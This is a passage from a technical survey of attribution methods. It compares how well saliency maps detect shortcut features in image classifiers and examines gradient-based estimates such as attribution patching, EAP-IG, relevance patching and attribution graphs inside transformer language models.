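The maps highlight the tag almost as much when the network doesn't use it as when it does, and for the dogs the plain gradient highlighted it slightly more when the network didn't use it. Guided backpropagation had the best scores for the faulty networks but also the most false alarms in every group. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no distinct shape for a map to outline.

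An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps of faulty and normal networks on unaltered images, and concluded that the methods cannot reveal an unknown shortcut. For guided backpropagation on the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75, so an engineer would have seen little difference. For the other three methods it was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. But two sound networks with different random seeds can also give different maps, and a difference alone doesn't show what is wrong. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about some methods.

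The experiment also used a simpler test for a suspected shortcut. The researchers had identified the faulty networks by pasting the tag into images and watching the predictions, which measures the tag's effect directly, without a map.

### What people can do with the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, usually with an explanation, and rated whether they would recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received a warning about possible shortcuts.

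Without a warning, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 when people saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier. With a warning, the medians were again 4 and 3, but this time the difference was not statistically significant. TCAV was the only kind of explanation that brought the median down to 2, and it did so only with a warning. It measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user has named, so it tests for the shortcut directly.

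These results are less encouraging than the experiment in which Grad-CAM showed that a network distinguished doctors from nurses by their faces and hairstyles. But that shortcut was visible and familiar, and the people looking for it had built the network. Adebayo and colleagues also mention a large study by Nguyen and colleagues in which attribution maps helped people no more than showing them the most similar training images.

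### Recent comparisons

*Playing the Network Backward* includes one of the most careful recent comparisons of the older methods. It uses 565 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the object pixel by pixel. Localisation is the share of the map's total absolute value inside the outline, so higher is better. Pixel flipping removes the top-ranked pixels step by step, without retraining, and averages the class score over the first 20%. A lower average means that the map's top-ranked pixels are ones the network depends on. Different networks' scores are on different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

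| Method | ViT-B/16: localisation | ViT-B/16: flipping | VGG-16: localisation | VGG-16: flipping | ResNet-50: localisation | ResNet-50: flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 0.522 | 10.96 | 0.481 | 5.91 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.533 | 9.24 | 0.549 | 5.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.458 | 7.93 | 0.550 | 11.89 | 0.510 | 5.83 |
| Grad-CAM | not tested | not tested | 0.557 | 12.47 | 0.664 | 6.15 |
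| ε-LRP | 0.592 | 6.88 | 0.613 | 8.61 | 0.603 | 5.14 |
| γ-LRP | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.601 | 10.07 | 0.711 | 4.53 |
| New method (Routing Game) | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.685 | 9.64 | 0.719 | 4.70 |

The researchers tuned each adjustable method on 50 other images, choosing the settings that gave the best localisation. γ-LRP gives extra weight to positive contributions. In ReLU networks, ε-LRP is nearly equivalent to gradient times input when ε is tiny. The values of ε here were 0.25 and 0.5, large enough to damp the influence of units that receive little evidence, which may explain why ε-LRP does better than that equivalence would suggest.

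The Routing Game is an adjustable form of αβ-LRP. Lowering its temperature concentrates the routes on the strongest connections. This gave it the best localisation on all three networks, but the LRP methods did better at pixel flipping. The two aims conflict even within the Routing Game. On ViT-B/16, choosing its settings for localisation instead of pixel flipping improved the localisation score from 0.549 to 0.711 but worsened the pixel-flipping score from 6.78 to 7.48. A map can therefore match a person's outline of the object more closely and be a worse guide to what the network depends on.

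Localisation scores can depend on how hits are counted. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value falls on the object. KernelSHAP scored highest on ViT-B/16, at 96%. But it assigns one value to a whole patch of the image, and the rule counted a hit if any part of the top patch touched the object. When the researchers instead picked one pixel of that patch at random, KernelSHAP lost its lead.

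### Which rankings agree?

SmoothGrad does better than the plain gradient on localisation and pixel flipping in all three networks, and adding noise to the image changes its maps only about half as much. In the retraining test by Hooker and colleagues, however, it did worse than the plain gradient. Besides the retraining, the two studies also differ in how they rank pixels. The recent comparison uses absolute values, while the retraining test apparently used signed values, which put strong negative evidence at the bottom of the ranking.

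Integrated gradients improves little on the plain gradient. It localises objects slightly better on all three networks, but in the pixel-flipping test it does slightly better on two and worse on VGG-16. It also failed to beat a random ranking in the retraining test. Completeness, its main theoretical advantage, doesn't seem to produce a better ranking of pixels.

Grad-CAM's ranking varies more from test to test than that of the other methods. Its maps change when the network's weights change, it localises objects well, and it did well with retraining on CIFAR-10, where smooth maps have an advantage. At pixel flipping it did worse than the plain gradient on both networks. It marks a large area around the object, and the first pixels flipped are often ones the network doesn't need.

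Guided backpropagation has the most consistently poor record. On ordinary tasks its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomised. It did worse than random rankings in tests with retraining, and it produced the most false alarms about planted tags. It passes only tests that use specially designed tasks, and the plain gradient passes those too.

The LRP methods are the hardest to rank. They do best at pixel flipping, but some of their maps keep much of their structure when the network's weights are random. After complete randomisation of VGG-16, the ε-LRP maps still had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the originals. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) introduces a benchmark, Meta-Rank, to address such disagreements by evaluating methods across many settings. Combining results makes a ranking less dependent on one data set or network, but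 it cannot determine whether a user should prefer a method that finds the pixels a network depends on or one whose maps change with everything the network has learned.

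## Do gradients work as coefficients inside language models?

Saliency maps are hard to test because there is no known right answer to compare them with. Inside a language model, however, researchers can replace one activation, rerun the rest of the model, and compare the change in the output with the change the gradient predicts. This directly tests the coefficient assumption on internal units instead of pixels.

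### What a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (3,072 numbers in Llama 3.2 3B). A stack of layers then adds its results to a running total at each token's position, called the residual stream. At the last position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

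Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query and a key for each position, and the dot product of a query and a key is a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights A_ij that add up to 1, and the head's output at position i is a weighted sum:

output_i = Σ_j A_ij · V·x_j

Here x_j is the input from position j and V is a matrix of learned weights. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It uses smooth variants of the ReLU activation function, such as GELU, and in many models it also multiplies two internal signals together (gating). Before each part, a normalisation step divides the numbers at a position by their typical size. Softmax, normalisation, activation functions and gating are nonlinear, and all the other steps are weighted sums.

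### Gradients on tokens

The gradient for a token is a vector with one derivative for each number in its embedding. Summing the absolute values of these derivatives measures how sensitive the output is to the token, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses this as a baseline method. Summing gradient times input across the embedding estimates the token's contribution to the output.

Gradients with respect to token embeddings are hard to interpret because a word cannot change slightly, the way a pixel can become slightly brighter. The points around a token's embedding do not correspond to any token. Since a gradient is only guaranteed to describe the effect of a tiny change, it describes the model's behavior on inputs the model never receives.

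Measuring a contribution requires a baseline, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary language models have no suitable one. They never learned to treat an embedding of zeros or a padding token as missing information. The paper studies a model trained to fill in masked tokens, for which the mask is a natural baseline. But that training covers only the mask and token embeddings themselves, while integrated gradients also uses blends of the two.

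Long outputs are also hard to attribute because the model chooses each token separately. Attributing every token of a 500-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt and to the answer tokens before it takes 624,750 numbers. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages such numbers over pairs of sentences, which makes them readable but can hide one decisive word in a long sentence.

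Recent tests have given mixed results. *GrAInS* (2025) compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients as ways to find influential tokens, and found integrated gradients the most reliable. *DMDIntel* (2026) masked the tokens that each method ranked highest. On HateXplain, a collection of hateful posts, masking the tokens chosen by integrated gradients greatly reduced accuracy, but the method concentrated on explicit slurs and missed words whose importance depended on context. Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, blame the linear approximation itself. They add second derivatives and a measure of the information lost by masking, and report more faithful attributions than existing methods.

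The comparisons also depend on how much text a test leaves in place. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) keeps this amount equal across methods. Under this control, some methods find a compact set of sufficient words, others find a broad set of relevant ones, and others spread their values over nearly all of the text.

### Patching an activation

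Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one detail. In a common test, the first prompt mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the model should continue with "Mary". The second prompt replaces the second "John" with another name, so the context does little to make either "Mary" or "John" the more likely continuation. The metric L is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

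The researcher records an activation n′ on the second prompt, then reruns the first prompt with n′ in place of the original activation n. The resulting change in L is the component's effect. This effect is a contribution relative to the baseline n′, which the model produced on real text. Token attribution has no baseline of this kind.

The drawback is that every component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects from a gradient instead:

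estimated effect = (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n

The estimate for each component multiplies the derivative, computed on the original prompt, by the change in a feature, so the derivative acts as a coefficient. Computing the estimates for all components takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

Suppose the two features of the running example, F(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) + 0.5·x2, are internal activations, with values (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0, 0) on the other:

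| Activation | Change | Gradient | Estimated effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| x2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The estimate is exact for x2 but misses the effect of x1 completely. If the researcher patched in the other direction, the gradient for x1 would be 1 and the estimate would be 2, twice the true effect.

### Flat attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching as a first filter. A researcher ranks the components by estimated effect, then patches the top ones to check the estimates. This exposes overestimates, but a component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero is never checked. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these false negatives.

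The first is saturated attention. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and the weight on the first is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. The difference is 5 on the original prompt and −5 on the other, and L rises one for one with the weight. Patching the query lowers the weight from 0.993 to 0.007, so L changes by −0.987. But the slope at 5 is only 0.0066, and multiplying it by the change of −10 in the score difference gives an estimate of −0.066, about 7% of the true value.

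Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly, using the patched query or key, and applies the gradient only to what comes after:

estimated effect = (A′ − A) · ∂L/∂A

In the example this gives −0.987. For all queries and keys together, the extra work costs less than two forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5% shrinks the estimated total to 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the results. In a 12-layer model where one layer carries the whole indirect effect, the estimate rises to about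 0.093. This is too high, but it makes the component more likely to be checked.

The two corrections make up AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared methods by the number of runs needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every gradient-free alternative they tried, and AtP\* did better than plain attribution patching. On a factual prompt about cities and countries, most of the improvement for attention came from recomputing the weights. GradDrop mattered less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective for two unrelated snippets of text, so its success does not depend on carefully matched prompts.

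### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Researchers also use these estimates to find circuits, small parts of a model that can perform a task without the rest. A circuit consists of components and the connections, or edges, between them. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 32,491 edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy's *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* applies the gradient estimate to edges. This method, called edge attribution patching (EAP), outperformed existing automated methods.

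Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced EAP's single gradient with an average, as in integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in five steps and computes the gradient at each step. EAP-IG also works with metrics that EAP cannot use, including a common one that measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. On the original prompt, that distance is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every component.

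EAP-IG differs from ordinary integrated gradients in that it moves the input embeddings in a straight line and lets the internal activations follow whatever curve results. Suppose an input z goes from 0 to 1, an internal activation is a = z², and the output is a². Patching a changes the output by 1. The gradient with respect to a is 2z², which averages 2/3 along the line, so the estimate is 2/3. Moving a itself in a straight line would give 1. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that recommends EAP-IG as its default, credits it with completeness, but this example shows that completeness need not hold for internal activations.

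Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with true patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all edges matched the true ranking less well than EAP's did. Its advantage was in the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a circuit.

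They also tested the circuits by replacing the activations on all other edges with those from the second prompt. On subject–verb agreement, EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, partly because it scored an essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low. EAP-IG avoided this. But on the task with Mary and John, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from true patching quickly passed 80%.

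### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the change in activation but multiply it by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes how to compute such coefficients in one backward pass by treating parts of the nonlinear steps as constants. For normalisation, the constant is the divisor. For GELU, which is x·Φ(x) with Φ rising from 0 to 1, the constant is Φ(x).

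Normalising a single number is an extreme case that shows why holding the divisor constant can help. Normalising divides the number by its size, so 3 and every other positive number become 1, and the gradient is zero. Patching 3 to −3 changes the output from 1 to −1, a change of −2. Attribution patching estimates 0, while holding the divisor at 3 gives the correct change, −6/3 = −2. If the patch changes 3 to 6 instead, the output stays at 1, so attribution patching's estimate of 0 is correct and holding the divisor at 3 wrongly gives a change of 1. Holding the divisor constant works when a patch changes the direction of an activation more than its size.

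Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with true patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John. The table gives the correlations for four of their eight models, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second:

| Activations | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753, 0.968 | 0.740, 0.853 | 0.391, 0.769 | 0.230, 0.549 |
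| Attention outputs | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.395, 0.569 |
| MLP outputs | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.471, 0.622 |

Relevance patching outperformed the plain gradient in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models, using the same amount of compute. The plain gradient was useless for the MLPs of GPT-2 large but nearly as good as relevance patching for those of Gemma2-2B, so its reliability on one model is weak evidence of its reliability on another. The largest model, Qwen2-7B, was the hardest for both methods. The results are correlations on a single task, and a correlation stays high even if every estimate is ten times too large.

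In a second experiment, on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps.

### Measuring the error

Two papers from 2026 try to predict and correct the error of attribution patching. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, start from the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a patch that changes an activation by δ,

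true effect = gradient·δ + ½·δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the Hessian with respect to that activation. Computing the extra term brings the cost for a component to about three times that of a single backward pass. If the term is as large as the original estimate, the estimate is unreliable. In the attention example, the term is −0.328, five times the estimate of −0.066, so the warning is justified. Adding it gives −0.39, which is closer to −0.987 but still far off. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one gives −0.99.

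On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Zhang and Wang traced the error to later layers, which respond nonlinearly to the patch. A gradient can therefore fail even for a component that is itself nearly linear. The curvature of a component's own activation function differed from that of the whole network by a factor of 2 to 66 and was almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting for the component's own curvature alone produced errors above 750%. The method needs smooth functions. It adds nothing in the running example, because a ReLU has no curvature on either side of its bend.

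*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) relies less on theory. Zhang and colleagues noticed that four components in GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the total error, and that the errors of different components on one prompt tend to have the same sign. Their method patches a small sample of components, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimates for the others. It then uses the rest of the budget to patch the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the whole budget on the largest estimates.

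Each component's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt. For factual completion, corrections learned on some prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on new prompts. Averaging over more prompts does not remove these errors, because the gradient is wrong in the same direction each time.

### Coefficients that rebuild the output

Relevance patching holds some of the nonlinear parts constant. If one holds all of them constant, including the attention weights, only weighted sums remain and the model is linear. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, does this for Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other models. For each prompt, he records the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation steps and one factor of each gated product, and treats them as constants during differentiation. The resulting matrices, which he calls the detached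 Jacobian, satisfy

y = Σ_i J_i·x_i

where x_i is the embedding of token i and y is the final output vector, from which the model computes the logits. The formula has no intercept because many of these models have no added constants. It reproduces y with a relative error of about one in a million, which is rounding error, while the ordinary derivatives do not reproduce it.

The matrices also appear to contain meaningful structure. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions dominate each matrix. The strongest correspond to words such as "bridge", "Golden" and "highway", although others have no clear relation to the prompt.

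These detached coefficients reproduce the output exactly only at the input where they were computed, whereas those of a ReLU network hold throughout a region. The ordinary gradient is still needed to predict how small changes to that input affect the output. For example, some of these models use the activation function Swish(x) = x·sigmoid(x), which equals 1.762 at x = 2. Holding the sigmoid constant gives a coefficient of 0.881, and 0.881 × 2 gives the correct output of 1.762. The true derivative is 1.091, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.182, which is too high. But if x rises to 2.1, the output increases by 0.109, as the true derivative predicts, while the constant coefficient predicts an increase of only 0.088.

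Golden acknowledges that his matrices become very different a short distance from the original input. He argues that this matters less for text, since the inputs are always whole tokens. But replacing one token with another also changes the matrices, so the original matrices do not predict the effect of the replacement.

The coefficients also depend on which parts one holds constant. For the product x1·x2 at (3, 2), holding x1 constant assigns the whole output of 6 to x2, and holding x2 constant assigns it to x1. Relevance patching's rule for gates assigns 3 to each. All three reproduce the output exactly. Golden holds the gate constant in gated layers, which gives it no credit, so an exact reconstruction cannot show that the gate was unimportant.

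### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use the same idea in *Circuit Tracing* to diagram how a model reaches its answer. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they first replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from features. Features are units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors constant and add the transcoder's errors as a fixed term, so the adjusted model produces exactly the original output.

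Between features, everything is now linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is

edge = activation of s × derivative of t's input with respect to s

and the edges into a feature add up to its input. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and on to the answer, "DAG".

One nonlinear step remains, because each feature is active only when its input exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and two edges supply 1.2 and 0.6, so the feature's activation is 1.8. Removing the first source leaves an input of 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls to 0. The edges correctly add up to the input, but removing the first source lowers the activation by 1.8, not by the 1.2 that its edge supplies.

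Ameisen and colleagues therefore checked the graphs by intervening on the original model. The influence of one feature on another, summed over all paths, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. When they disturbed the adjusted model and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences grew over further layers, especially in size, and the researchers suspect the constant normalisation divisors cause this.

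### Why attention went where it did

Attribution graphs hold attention constant, so they don't explain why the model attends to particular words. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options and omits the step that identifies 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that this limitation makes many of their graphs essentially useless.

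*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly fills the gap. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so if each is a sum of features, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of query and key features. In the first example, features for the name of an aunt or uncle at both the query and key positions contributed strongly. When the researchers removed this feature from the keys at "Sally", the model predicted other typical names for aunts. In the second, the relevant heads responded to a "correct answer" feature at 1945, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's choice.

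Each term in an attention score involves a query feature and a key feature. As with x1·x2, the effect of one depends on the other, so neither has a coefficient of its own. The score is linear in the query once the key is fixed. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses this linearity and finds small sets of interpretable directions in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B.

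Splitting the score does not fully explain the attention weight, because softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at every position. A score of 4 gets nearly all the attention if the other scores are near 0 and very little if one of them is 9. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position but have no automatic way to find the ones that determined the weight. Their method also loses some of the earlier exactness. To track individual heads, they replace the transcoder with features of the residual stream at every layer, so the edges through the MLPs are again ordinary gradients of a nonlinear function.
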